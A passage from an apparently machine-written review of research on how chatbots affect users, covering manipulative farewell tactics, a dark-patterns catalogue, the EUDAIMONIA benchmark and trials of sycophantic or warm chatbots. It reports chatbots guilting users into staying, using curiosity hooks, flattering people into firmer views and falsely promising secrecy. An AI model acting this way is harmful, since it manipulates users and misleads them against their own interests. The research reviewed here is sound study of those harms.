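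News reports have often repeated that manipulative goodbyes raise activity "up to 14 times". That figure compares an average of 3.60 messages after the strongest tactic with 0.23 after a neutral goodbye, an increase of 3.37, or between 14 and 15 times the baseline. The baseline is tiny because at least three-quarters of the people who said goodbye and received a goodbye in return sent nothing more. If the neutral group had averaged 0.46 messages, the increase would have been about seven times the baseline. The strongest tactic brought in three or four extra messages of about five words each and kept people for another 82 seconds.

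An effect size gives the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations, and psychologists usually call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. For messages, "one more thing" had a large effect (1.31), while the other four tactics had roughly medium ones (0.43 to 0.67). A neutral goodbye closes the conversation, while "I want to say one more thing" practically requires the other person to ask what it is, so some of the effect may come from leaving a sentence unfinished, with or without emotional pressure. A fairer comparison would have included a reply that asked a useful question, such as whether the user wanted a reminder for tomorrow.

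In a second experiment, with 1,160 people, the "one more thing" reply worked as well after five minutes of chat as after fifteen, so its effect doesn't depend on a long attachment. Neither experiment tested whether people came back the next day, and measuring the effect of weeks of such replies would take a longer trial.

### Curiosity, anger and the wish to leave

Curiosity seems to have kept people talking more than enjoyment did. In the second experiment, those who got the "one more thing" reply rated the prospect of continuing about as enjoyable as those who got a neutral goodbye, but they were much more curious (68 against about 51 on a 100-point scale). In the first experiment, angrier people sent more messages but didn't stay longer, which is consistent with people sending a complaint and then leaving. Guilt made no detectable difference, perhaps because people feel little obligation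 to a chatbot they met 15 minutes earlier. People rated these feelings after the conversation, so the ratings are weaker evidence than the message counts.

The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued. In about 75% of them the participant said again that they were leaving, and in 43% they were polite about it. One person whom Jessie had grabbed by the arm offered to talk again "after 8:00 pm EST". Another asked, "Are you threatening me?" A company's engagement metrics would count all of these messages, including those from people who were trying to leave.

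The last experiment looked at how the tactics might harm a company. It had 1,137 people read a short exchange from a fictional app and rate how they would react. Replies in which the app grabbed the user's arm or said "I exist solely for you" made people much more inclined to stop using the app and warn others about it. People were also more inclined to think the company deserved to be sued. De Freitas and colleagues didn't measure trust directly. Their closest measure was how manipulative people found the reply, and people rated all five tactics as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye.

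"One more thing" kept people longest, and they wanted to leave the app no more than after a neutral reply. De Freitas says in an interview for Karpas (2026), *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, that people are not very good at noticing this kind of manipulation. This doesn't quite fit his own data, in which readers rated the hook as more manipulative than a plain goodbye but didn't hold it against the app. A later summary, HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026), adds that people who sense an intent to manipulate are less likely to stay because they are curious, so noticing may offer some protection.

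In the Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), De Freitas advised companies to reconsider these tactics, or at least to use only some of them. A company that A/B tested both time spent and retention would probably choose the second option anyway, dropping messages in which the chatbot pretends to grab the user's arm and keeping those that use curiosity to delay the user's exit. This assumes that people would act as they say they would. Readers of a made-up exchange have no companion to lose, and someone who has talked to a Replika every night for a year might forgive much more.

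### A catalogue of dark patterns

A chatbot's design can work against the user at many points besides the goodbye. Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria (2026) tried to list the others in *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots*, a report for the Center for Democracy and Technology, a nonprofit in Washington. They collected dark patterns that researchers had already described in websites, games and social networks, kept the 37 that could apply to chatbots, and looked for examples in real products. They sorted the patterns into five groups.

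| Group | Example |
|---|---|
| Data and memory exploitation | A tester asked Meta AI to keep a secret. It replied "Cross my heart, won't tell a soul", although company staff may read chats. |
| Informationally misleading design | When ChatGPT suggests a break, a large black button continues the chat. The way out is small text reading "This was helpful". |
| User autonomy compromised for engagement | ChatGPT ended an answer with a teaser: "If you want, I'll tell you what it is". |
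| False social and emotional connection | The companion app Kindroid created social media accounts for its companions, on which paying users can post on a companion's behalf. |
| Incentivized and coercive monetization | Replika sent a user blurred "romantic selfies" that the user couldn't open, then talked of upgrading "to the pro version together". |

The break reminder shows why design details matter. OpenAI could truthfully say that ChatGPT encourages people to take breaks, even though the screen would make carrying on easier than stopping.

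Other entries are less convincing. When a tester asked about furniture for a feng shui room, ChatGPT and Claude both asked for the room's dimensions. The report lists this as an example of drawing out more personal information than the user meant to share, but a human decorator would have asked the same thing. Joshi and colleagues accept that such questions can be helpful and worry more about persistent ones. They also include patterns they haven't seen in any chatbot, such as threatening to erase a companion's memories unless the user pays. They have no evidence that companies time ads to moments of distress.

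Designers and regulators can use the 37 patterns as a checklist, but the patterns don't show how chatbots usually behave. Chatbots give different answers to the same prompt, and Joshi and colleagues warn that their examples may not recur. They also count a pattern whether or not anybody intended it. That makes sense from the user's perspective, but it means that a pattern is not evidence of a company's motives.

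### Psychologists' worries as a scored test

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions for comparing models. Older benchmarks of manipulative behaviour, such as DarkBench and HumaneBench, relied largely on prompts written for testing. In *Eudaimonia*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) wanted messages closer to those people really send. They published the benchmark, also called EUDAIMONIA, in May 2026 and later added models released in September.

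They began by asking more than 30 psychologists, in two listening sessions, which habits of chatbots worried them most. They also consulted safety staff at AI companies and lawyers involved in cases over young users' deaths. From these conversations and earlier research they wrote a code of conduct, and the benchmark scores nine kinds of violation:

- Four concern passing for human or having a human life. The model fakes human speech habits such as hesitations, speaks as one of "us" humans, fails to say it is an AI when the user seems to take it for a person, or invents personal experiences.
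- Four more concern closeness. The model claims feelings, defers to the user even when the user is wrong, flatters, or offers itself as a substitute for other people when the user is lonely or upset.
- The last is the engagement hook, any tactic that prolongs the conversation or encourages a return beyond what the user asked for.

The test messages come from WildChat, a public collection of conversations that people agreed to share in return for free access to ChatGPT. Huang and colleagues used AI models to search it for casual opening messages to which ChatGPT had given a violating reply. They kept 322 and had models rewrite other real messages to produce 647 more. They then listed the violations each message could provoke, 3,147 checks in all. A Claude model judged each new model's reply.

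Grok-4.7 had the lowest violation rate, at 13.8% of checks, followed by GPT-6-Astra at 19.2%, GPT-5.5 at 27.2% and Claude Opus 5.5 at 28.6%. Gemini 3.8 Flash had a rate of about 34%. Grok-3, which xAI released only 19 months before Grok-4.7, had the highest rate, at 67.3%. Most of the freely downloadable models from DeepSeek and Alibaba had rates around 60%. Users would see much lower rates in ordinary chat, because the researchers selected messages that older models had already failed on.

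Progress has been uneven. Even Grok-4.7 failed 53% of the checks on disclosing that it is an AI. General ability doesn't seem to determine how well a model does on these checks, as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Astra both scored higher than Grok-4.7 on a broad index of intelligence. Giving Claude Opus 4.6 more time to reason left its rate at 31%.

The ranking could be skewed if companies trained their September models on the messages published in May. But Grok-4.7 and GPT-6-Astra also came first and second, with somewhat higher violation rates, on 229 longer conversations that Huang and colleagues have never released. The judge, which comes from one of the companies under test, could also skew the ranking, but judges from OpenAI and Google produced nearly the same one.

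Individual verdicts are less reliable. When the researchers reworded messages slightly without changing the meaning, the verdict flipped in 22% of comparisons, and in 39% of those about engagement hooks. The flips went both ways about equally, so they largely cancel out in an average over thousands of checks. Still, the gap between GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 is weak evidence of a real difference. On flattery, the Claude judge agreed with people in only 70% of comparisons, while pairs of people agreed with each other in 90%.

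Huang and colleagues describe the nine behaviours as precursors of harm and say they are not claiming that a violating reply harms the user. They write that measuring harm would require following users over time. They also acknowledge that not everyone shares the value judgements in their code. The overall score gives equal weight to a check for a stray "we" and a check for discouraging a lonely person from seeing friends, so a company could improve its rank considerably by fixing the less important habits.

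### Grok with its companions switched on

Grok probably ranked first despite its record as a product because EUDAIMONIA sends a model only the user's message, with no standing instructions. The code also lets an informed adult ask for role-play. A good score for the model alone therefore doesn't apply to companions such as Ani, which xAI instructed to be jealous.

Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews media and technology for families, tested Grok using teen accounts on Grok's app, its website and X between November 2025 and 22 January 2026. Common Sense Media's *Grok* (2026) rates the overall risk "Unacceptable".

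Grok's companions use streaks and relationship levels, both borrowed from games. A streak rewards people for using the app every day, so they lose out if they skip one. Relationship levels treat closeness like a score to build up. Grok's push notifications can continue a sexual scenario after the user has put the phone down. According to Joshi and colleagues, Replika also has streaks, and its users can spend the rewards on clothes or furniture for their companion.

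Common Sense Media also warns parents that Grok's companions may act jealous, compare themselves with the user's real friends or try to influence decisions. In long conversations, companions meant for teenagers began to answer in the voices of the adult ones, with explicit content. A test of a single opening message would miss this failure. It is serious even if it is rare, because one case shows that the safeguard can break.

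The testers established that Grok's streaks and levels exist and encourage daily use, whatever xAI's reasons for building them. The assessment also concludes that these features create dependency. That may be true, but test accounts can't show whether teenagers come to depend on Grok because of them. That would require studying teenagers who use it.

### Assistants and companions side by side

None of these tests sent the same messages to both general assistants and companion apps. The farewell audit covered only companion apps, and EUDAIMONIA covers only the models that assistants run on. Their percentages aren't comparable either, because the audit used ordinary goodbyes and EUDAIMONIA uses messages picked because they cause problems.

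Joshi and colleagues looked at both general-purpose assistants and companion apps. In their examples, ChatGPT and Claude mostly prolong a conversation with follow-up questions and offers of more help, while Replika and other companion apps draw on affection, guilt and gifts. A user can ignore an offer to make a packing list more easily than a plea not to leave. They chose the examples by hand, so the contrast between the products is only suggestive, but it fits what the companies sell.

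The farewell experiments give some reason to doubt that assistants are therefore harmless. The tactic that held people longest was the promise of one more thing, which worked after five minutes of conversation and without a declaration of love. ChatGPT's teaser has almost exactly the same form, though it came at the end of an answer rather than after a goodbye. These studies did not measure how often ChatGPT does this or how many people stay because of it. Sending ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini the same 200 goodbyes that Replika received would be an easy way to start.

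## Experiments with single conversations

De Freitas and colleagues changed only how a chatbot said goodbye, but other researchers have changed how it treats the user throughout a conversation. They usually recruit people through a paid survey website, randomly assign each person to a more or less flattering chatbot, and ask them questions as soon as the chat ends.

With enough participants, a single-conversation experiment gives good evidence of how a chatbot's behaviour affects people's immediate judgement. It gives poor evidence about habit, dependence or lasting harm, because the session ends within an hour or so and nobody has to come back. A small effect after one chat could build up over a year of daily use, or it could fade as people learn to discount the chatbot's praise.

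### Advice about a quarrel

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 800 American adults to recall a real conflict and discuss it with GPT-4o over eight rounds of messages. The researchers instructed the chatbot to treat what half the participants had done as reasonable and morally acceptable, and what the other half had done as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The quoted wording appears in an earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025).

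In two other experiments, people imagined themselves in a dilemma from the Reddit forum where readers vote on who was at fault. Readers had blamed the poster, but GPT-4o had not. Participants read one reply, which either took the poster's side or agreed with the Reddit verdict. All three experiments used seven-point scales.

| Experiment | People | Feeling in the right, after flattery | Willingness to repair, after flattery |
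|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dilemma, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 (62%) | −1.45 (28%) |
| Imagined dilemma, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 (43%) | −1.03 (21%) |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 (25%) | −0.49 (10%) |

Willingness to repair combines apologising, doing something to improve the situation, and changing one's own behaviour. The effects are much smaller for real conflicts, probably because people already have firm views about their own lives. In the live chat, the paper's margins of error imply effect sizes of about 0.6 for feeling in the right and 0.25 for willingness to repair. Cheng and colleagues also analysed letters participants wrote to the other person. After a critical reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% after a flattering one.

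Neither a warm tone nor the label made a detectable difference to these judgements. People trusted a reply less when they thought an AI had written it, but it influenced them just as much. The flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may partly explain their effect.

The comparison is between an assistant that praises users and one that blames them. The flattering version endorsed people's actions about as often as leading commercial models did in 2025, but no company sells an assistant instructed to condemn its users. Some of the gap may therefore exist because criticism made people more apologetic. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition, and explain that people often took "neutral" replies as approval.

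It's also unclear who was at fault in the real conflicts. The researchers deliberately asked about ambiguous ones, such as those over leaving someone out, and heard only the participant's side. Some people who became surer they were right may have had good reason to be. The experiment measured what people intended to do, and the researchers didn't check whether they later apologised.

### Political opinions

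Rathje, Ye and colleagues ran three experiments on political views with 3,285 people (*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, 2025). In the first, 1,083 Americans talked to GPT-4o. According to Hedrih (*Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*, 2026), one group discussed gun control with a version instructed to validate their views, another with one instructed to question them, and a third with one given no special instructions. A control group talked about cats and dogs.

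Iyer (2025) reports in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* that the validating chatbot made people's views 2.68 percentage points more extreme and raised their certainty by 4.04 points, while the questioning one made views 2.28 points less extreme. These shifts are small, but they came from one short chat about a subject on which most Americans made up their minds long ago. The chatbot without special instructions had no significant effect on extremity, contrary to the researchers' prediction.

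The third experiment separated the effects of facts from those of validation. Chatbots that used facts to support the user's view made opinions more extreme than chatbots that used facts to challenge it. When the chatbots gave no facts, opinions ended up about equally extreme whether the chatbots agreed or disagreed with the user. Validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. A chatbot could therefore make someone's political opinions more extreme without praise, by choosing which facts to mention.

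Rathje and colleagues also found that people saw the flattering chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. After talking to a flattering one, they rated themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy.

### Thirty decisions, with and without advice

Cheng's team compared one chatbot with another, so their results can't show whether people would have decided better without a chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, included a group that decided without one. They gave each of 1,510 Americans ten problems from a set of 30, such as how much of $3 to give a stranger, how to divide savings between a safe account and a stock fund, or how much tax someone owes. Most of the problems involved real money.

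Participants first said which way they were leaning on a problem. They then decided either straight away or after chatting for about three minutes with GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. The model had either ordinary instructions or extra instructions to make participants feel confident in their leaning. Each participant went through all three conditions on different problems.

The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, since 62% of the arguments it raised supported the person's leaning. Without a chat, the final choices of people who leaned in opposite directions were about one standard deviation apart. Talking to the ordinary chatbot narrowed that gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or roughly a fifth. The narrowing was at least marginally significant for ten problems, while choices moved apart for only one, the price people would pay for coffee. Conlon and Schwardmann had asked 249 researchers what a sycophantic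 chatbot would do to people's choices, and 82% expected it to widen the gap.

When the chatbot had extra instructions to flatter, 77% of its arguments supported the person's leaning, and the gap between people's choices barely narrowed. Even then, the gap was no wider than if they had decided alone.

Narrower gaps aren't necessarily better. Seven of the problems had a correct answer, and on those the ordinary chatbot reduced people's errors by 0.12 standard deviations, a small improvement. The rest had no correct answer. A cautious saver and a gambler may both be right to choose differently, and a narrower gap between them could just mean that both moved toward the chatbot's opinion. People became more confident on these problems too, but nobody can check whether that confidence was justified.

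### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement disappears once the comparisons are lined up.

| Experiment | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Flattering or condemning chatbot | Flattered people surer they were right |
| Rathje and colleagues | Flattering chatbot or a chat about pets | Views more extreme |
| Rathje and colleagues | Ordinary chatbot or a chat about pets | No significant change in extremity |
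| Conlon and Schwardmann | Ordinary chatbot or no chat | Choices closer together |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Extra-flattering or ordinary chatbot | Choices further apart |

In all three sets of experiments, people favoured their existing side more strongly after talking to a flattering chatbot than after talking to a less flattering or critical one. Compared with no advice, the ordinary chatbot had no detectable harmful effect on political views and made people's decisions more alike. The results conflict only if Cheng's are taken to show how using a chatbot compares with deciding alone.

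The effect also depends on the subject. On a tax problem, the chatbot has all the relevant information and can contribute facts that the user lacks. Conlon and Schwardmann found more convergence in conversations where the chatbot stated more facts, but no link between convergence and how long people chatted, so the information probably caused most of the convergence. In a quarrel between friends, the chatbot has only what one of them has typed. Even an honest chatbot can add little except questions, and the user's opinion of themselves is at stake.

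This explanation has limits. The ordinary chatbot narrowed gaps about as much on moral problems as on others, though deciding whether to share $3 with a stranger is much less personal than deciding whether you mistreated your sister. Users are also not necessarily protected when a question has a right answer. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, 557 people tried to discover a hidden rule, a classic test of whether people look only for evidence that fits their guess. Conlon and Schwardmann cite the results as evidence that chatbots may strengthen that habit.

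They suggest that people expect a chatbot to take their side and mentally correct for it. In support of this, people who used AI at least weekly converged more than people who used it less. But Cheng's participants often described flattering chatbots as "objective" or "fair", and Rathje's participants thought such chatbots were unbiased. People may correct for flattery about an investment more easily than for flattery about themselves, though none of these experiments tested that directly.

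### Which chatbot people prefer

After discussing a real conflict, people rated the flattering chatbot's answers 9% higher in quality than the condemning one's. They trusted its competence 8% more and its morals 9% more, and said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. The condemning chatbot had just called their behaviour unacceptable, so these differences could reflect dislike of being condemned rather than a liking for flattery. Even so, this is the result most often quoted as proof that flattery brings users back.

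In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested how people rate an ordinary model against versions that flatter more or less, which a company needs to know when deciding how to adjust its product. They used four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One was instructed to put accuracy first, one to be mildly sycophantic and one to be strongly sycophantic, while the ordinary version had none of these instructions. When a simulated user kept insisting on a wrong answer to factual questions, the accuracy-first version was right 82% of the time, the ordinary one 60% and the strongly sycophantic one 9%.

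Naveed and Fain then had 200 people discuss topics such as a four-day working week with one of the versions. Another 198 people got feedback from one of the versions on emails they had written. People found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and trusted it less than the ordinary one. They didn't rate either sycophantic version significantly higher than the ordinary one. Which version people used made no detectable difference to how often they changed their opinions or how good their final emails were. With only about 50 people per version in each study, modest differences could easily have gone unnoticed.

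Hall and Hart found a similar pattern in an experiment where 438 people discussed a relationship problem with a chatbot, according to Lee's Korean article *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (2026). People enjoyed a validating chatbot more than a challenging one and were keener to use it again, but they felt they had learned more from the challenging one and wrote longer replies to it. They liked a standard chatbot about as much as the validating one. In an experiment with 224 people, Sun and Wang (2025) found that adding sycophancy to an already friendly chatbot made it seem less authentic and lowered trust.

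People seem to dislike being challenged by a chatbot more than they want extra flattery from one. Ordinary chatbots already agree with their users a good deal, so more flattery may add little to users' approval.

### Is the market pushing towards more flattery?

Cheng and colleagues conclude that companies have little reason to curb sycophancy, because people prefer it and it encourages them to return. Conlon and Schwardmann looked for signs that the market is increasing sycophancy.

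The researchers first sent 60 standard opening messages, two for each problem, to 102 other models from 17 companies and counted the arguments for and against the user's leaning in each reply. On average, every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. But about three-quarters were less sycophantic than the experiment's ordinary chatbot, and all were less sycophantic than the extra-flattering one. The researchers found no significant trend in sycophancy among models released since 2024.

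To measure demand, the researchers asked people after each chat how useful and enjoyable it had been, and whether they wanted the same chatbot or a different one for a later problem. For a randomly chosen 1% of participants, one of these choices counted, which gave everyone some reason to answer honestly. People found the extra-flattering chatbot slightly less useful (by 0.07 points on a five-point scale) and slightly less enjoyable (by 0.03). They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, though that difference could be due to chance. They were 5.6 percentage points more likely to want GPT-5.2 again than the older GPT-4o, so they did notice other differences between chatbots and choose accordingly.

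AI could also do more harm if people used it mainly where it misleads them. Before each decision except the last, participants said whether they would rather chat with AI about the current problem or a later one. They chose AI more often for complex problems and those with a right answer, and less often for moral ones. Conlon and Schwardmann found no evidence that people favoured AI where it did least to bring choices together, or that frequent users were easier to mislead.

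This is fairly good evidence that people don't want a more flattering assistant for help with budgets and lotteries. It is much weaker evidence about what people want when they seek comfort after a break-up, since the set included no problems like that. Every model in the supply test got the same instructions, so the test couldn't measure what a company adds when it turns a model into a companion such as Ani. Some evidence from a real product also suggests the opposite, since users reportedly preferred the GPT-4o update that OpenAI later withdrew for sycophancy, though they may have liked it for other reasons.

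The two teams' conclusions are compatible. Conlon and Schwardmann compared a sycophantic chatbot with a more sycophantic one, so they didn't test whether people would accept a balanced one. Naveed and Fain's results suggest that many people would like a balanced chatbot less. If so, a company gains little by adding flattery to an assistant but loses approval by removing it, and the market keeps sycophancy near its current level. A registered experiment, *The supply and demand of AI sycophancy*, will measure how much people would pay for an AI that fits the ratings they give, which is closer to a real purchase than any of these tests.

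### What the chatbot replaces

Ben Tappin argues in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* (2026) that whether a chatbot does harm depends on what its user would have done otherwise. In one experiment he cites, people spent 15 minutes talking to GPT-3, talking to a stranger online, watching YouTube or sitting with their thoughts. Talking to the chatbot and talking to the stranger reduced loneliness by about the same amount, while watching YouTube and sitting alone did not reduce it. The chatbot therefore looks helpful compared with YouTube, and about as helpful as talking to a stranger. It might look harmful compared with seeing a friend, which the experiment didn't test.

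Tappin applies this to Cheng's experiments. Someone who has fallen out with her sister might otherwise talk to her husband or a friend, or think it over alone. She probably wouldn't consult a machine instructed to condemn her. Her friends may well take her side, perhaps more firmly than a chatbot would. Cheng's team also reports that AI models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, but the humans were mostly strangers on Reddit and advice columnists. In one of the three sets of messages behind that figure, the human rate was zero by design, because the researchers had picked only posts where readers had blamed the person who wrote them.

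On the seven-point scale, willingness to repair averaged roughly 4.9 after the condemning chatbot and 4.4 after the flattering one. The flattering chatbot's effect on the woman depends on what she would have done instead. If an hour with a loyal friend would have left her at 4.2, the chatbot made an apology slightly more likely. If she would have slept on it and woken up at 4.7, the chatbot did some harm. The 4.2 and 4.7 are invented, because the experiment tested neither alternative.

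The experiment is still relevant despite Tappin's argument, and he calls it well designed for comparing more and less sycophantic AI. When a company chooses between two versions of a chatbot, each user's alternative to one version is the other. A version that leaves people less willing to make up with their families is worse in that respect, even if both versions are better than a bad friend. For that decision, Cheng's experiments lack a comparison with a chatbot that neither praises nor condemns the user and asks how the sister saw the situation.

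## Randomised trials lasting weeks

Ibrahim and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,099 people that compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one, which laid out several points of view on a conflict without agreeing or disagreeing. After a single conversation, the sycophantic group was no more inclined than the neutral group to blame the other person, and no worse at taking that person's perspective. Cheng's team had compared a flattering chatbot with a condemning one. They asked somewhat different questions, but a good part of the effect they found may have come from the condemning chatbot.

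To study how confiding in a chatbot every evening affects people, researchers randomly assign participants to a chatbot and pay them to keep using it for days or weeks. These trials are the best evidence on lasting effects, but some participants drop out, which rarely happens in a half-hour experiment. Random assignment makes the groups alike at the start, but if the loneliest people in the chatbot group get bored and quit, that group will look less lonely at the end even if nobody's loneliness has changed.

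### Three weeks of flattery

For their main trial, Ibrahim and colleagues recruited 1,400 American adults and reported results for 1,364. Three groups had 12 conversations over three weeks with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, and a fourth group got no chatbot. The conversations were about situations where people are tempted to do something unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so uncritical support could harm them. About 16% of people in the chatbot groups dropped out, compared with 10% in the fourth group.

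Over the three weeks, people given the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with real social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for people given the neutral one (d = 0.20). With a gap that size, the average person given the neutral chatbot is more satisfied than about 58% of those given the sycophantic one. The two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people (d = −0.03).

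It isn't clear which chatbot caused the gap. Ibrahim and colleagues write that sycophantic AI reduces satisfaction, but they compare it only with the neutral chatbot. The group without a chatbot filled in only the first and last surveys, so there is no measure of how satisfied people would have been during those weeks without one. The neutral group might have come to like their friends a little more after hearing a friend's side fairly stated a dozen times. Satisfaction was also an exploratory measure rather than one of the trial's four main ones, which makes the finding more likely to be a fluke, though the researchers had listed the measure in advance.

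The researchers' explanation is that the sycophantic chatbot competes with friends at making people feel understood. In one study, 228 people rated how much they wanted different kinds of support from someone close to them or from an AI. They wanted more understanding (d = 0.77) and validation (d = 0.64) from a person, but about as much practical advice from either. In a second study, 391 people talked to a sycophantic or neutral chatbot, and the sycophantic one got higher ratings for understanding (d = 0.54) and validation (d = 0.73) but not for practical advice.

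In a third study, 592 people reported what they expected from their next conversation with a friend, relative or partner. Those who had just talked to the sycophantic chatbot expected to need slightly more effort to make themselves understood (d = 0.18). They also felt more strongly that they had already talked the matter through enough (d = 0.26).

The same pattern appeared in the three-week trial. People with the neutral chatbot felt 0.56 points better understood by the people in their lives than by the chatbot, while the difference was only 0.13 for people with the sycophantic one. Statistically, this narrower gap accounted for about 41% of the difference in social satisfaction. But the gap itself was not randomised, and someone who was getting on badly with her family that month would probably feel less understood by them and enjoy their company less, whatever the chatbot did.

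Only one of the four main measures showed an effect. People generally preferred to take personal problems to friends and family, and the sycophantic chatbot made that preference 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale (d = 0.19). It made no detectable difference to how well people felt understood by others, how humble they were about their opinions, or whether they thought themselves better than average. It also didn't affect their general mood differently from the other chatbots. The effects weren't concentrated among people with few social ties.

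Three weeks of flattery slightly changed where people would turn for advice, and may have made their social lives a little less satisfying. Changes this small would be hard to notice in one person, but they could add up across hundreds of millions of users if they last.

### Warmth at five settings

A chatbot can also be appealing because it behaves like a friend. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) studied what they call relationship-seeking, in which a chatbot jokes, expresses feelings, claims to have lived through things, and shows a personal interest in the user.

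The researchers controlled how friendly the model was by changing its internal calculations. As a language model reads text, each of its layers turns the text into long lists of numbers, which later layers use to predict the next word. The researchers trained one extra list, called a steering vector, on about 16,000 pairs of replies, one friendly and one distant. Adding this list to the numbers at one of the middle layers makes friendly replies more likely, and subtracting it makes distant ones more likely. Adding only half of it has a weaker effect. They used five settings of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, from −1 (cold and formal) through 0 (the ordinary model) to +1 (very warm).

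The trial steered the model instead of using written instructions, which are simpler but which users can override. When simulated users asked for a different manner partway through a conversation, models with written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale of warmth, while the steered model shifted by less than a quarter of a point. But steering the model to be warmer also raised its sycophancy score, from 37% at the coldest setting to 89% at the warmest, over a slightly wider range than the trial used. The trial therefore can't fully separate friendliness from flattery.

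The main trial enrolled 2,028 British adults, who talked to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. About 90% completed the trial. The researchers also randomised whether people discussed personal matters or UK policy, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people had a single session, and 87% returned for a survey about a month later. People weren't randomly assigned to the one-session or four-week study, so differences between their results are weaker evidence.

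In the first session, people rated the warm settings 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because ratings of the warm settings had fallen and ratings of the cold ones had risen. People never found the warm settings clearly more helpful. A company that compared versions only on first impressions would overestimate the lasting appeal of warmth nearly threefold.

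Chatbots can also, it seems, be too warm. People liked the chatbot best, and became most attached to it, at +0.5 rather than at +1. Kirk and colleagues placed the typical model released in 2025 at about +0.28 on the same scale. If that's right, companies stood to gain by making their models a bit warmer, but had no reason to go as far as +1.

### Attachment without a gain in well-being

Every Friday, participants rated how sad they were that the week's conversations had finished. Warm settings raised these ratings by 6 points out of 100 compared with cold ones. They also raised ratings of feeling understood by 10 points, and made people slightly more reliant on the chatbot and slightly more comfortable telling it personal things. Sadness grew over the month, somewhat faster with the warm settings. But most of the growth came in the last week, when people were about to lose the chatbot for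 good, so it may reflect that loss more than a bond that had been strengthening all month.

When the study ended, people could spend a little extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. This rate didn't differ on average between warm and cold settings, because people with the coldest setting also said goodbye fairly often. The odds of a goodbye were about twice those after a single session, which implies that about 28% said goodbye after one session.

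The warm settings increased people's stated intention to seek AI companionship by about 6 points, and talking about personal matters increased it by 7.5. A single session of either had no detectable effect a month later. This is some of the best evidence that repeated use of a friendly chatbot can increase demand for AI companionship, although people may not act on the intentions they state.

Kirk and colleagues also borrowed from addiction research the idea that people may keep wanting something they enjoy less and less. They classed 23% of participants as showing signs of this, because their sadness about stopping rose while their liking fell. For every 23 people who got a warm chatbot rather than a cold one, one more showed this pattern. For a warm chatbot and personal topics together, it was one in 11. The category requires only that the two ratings moved in opposite directions over a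 month, not that anyone tried to cut down and couldn't, so it falls well short of emotional dependence.

The researchers used standard questionnaires to measure depression, anxiety, loneliness, social contact and general well-being. The difference between warm and cold settings was 0.00 standard deviations for emotional health (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 for social health (−0.02 to 0.10). The trial was large enough to make an average effect of much more than a tenth of a standard deviation unlikely in either direction. This null result applies to a few minutes of use a day for a month, and to warm chatbots compared with cold ones rather than with no chatbot.

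Discussing personal matters rather than policy left people with slightly worse emotional health (−0.06 standard deviations). The personal group ended up about the same as people who had only one session, while the policy group was better off by 0.09, so Kirk and colleagues suspect a missed benefit rather than direct harm. That explanation deserves little weight, because the comparison with the one-session group wasn't randomised and the paper's interval of 0.08 to 0.25 for the 0.09 figure looks like a misprint.

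In Kirk's trial, people felt less understood by the chatbot each week, and the decline was faster with the warm settings. In Ibrahim's trial, they felt more understood over time, especially with the sycophantic chatbot, even though the chatbot forgot everything between sessions. The two teams used different models, schedules and questions, any of which could explain the different results. People may also tire of friendliness sooner than they tire of agreement. By the twentieth session, they might be bored of a chatbot's jokes but still like hearing that they were right about this week's quarrel. However, Kirk's warm settings probably agreed with people more too, which weakens that explanation.

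### Voice, topic and time spent

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a study by MIT and OpenAI, tested other design choices. The researchers asked people to use ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to one of three daily tasks: discussing a set personal topic, a set impersonal topic or anything they liked.

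The results cover only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled. Some dropped out, and the researchers excluded others who skipped too many tasks, sent too few messages or didn't keep to their assigned mode. This 61% loss is a serious weakness, because people who stick with a talking chatbot for a month may differ from those who stick with a typed one.

| Comparison | Randomised? | Loneliness (1–4) | Emotional dependence (1–5) | Problematic use (1–5) |
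|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engaging voice, against text | Yes | −0.03 | −0.11 | −0.04 |
| Neutral voice, against text | Yes | −0.04 | −0.07 | −0.03 |
| Personal topics, against free choice | Yes | +0.03 | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| One standard deviation more time per day | No | +0.03 | +0.10 | +0.04 |

The differences between the randomised groups are small. The largest, 0.11 points on dependence, is about 0.15 standard deviations. The differences also go against the common expectation that a humanlike voice is more dangerous than text. This may be partly because the text replies were more emotional. An automatic classifier found empathy in 47% of text replies, compared with 43% for the engaging voice and 29% for the neutral one.

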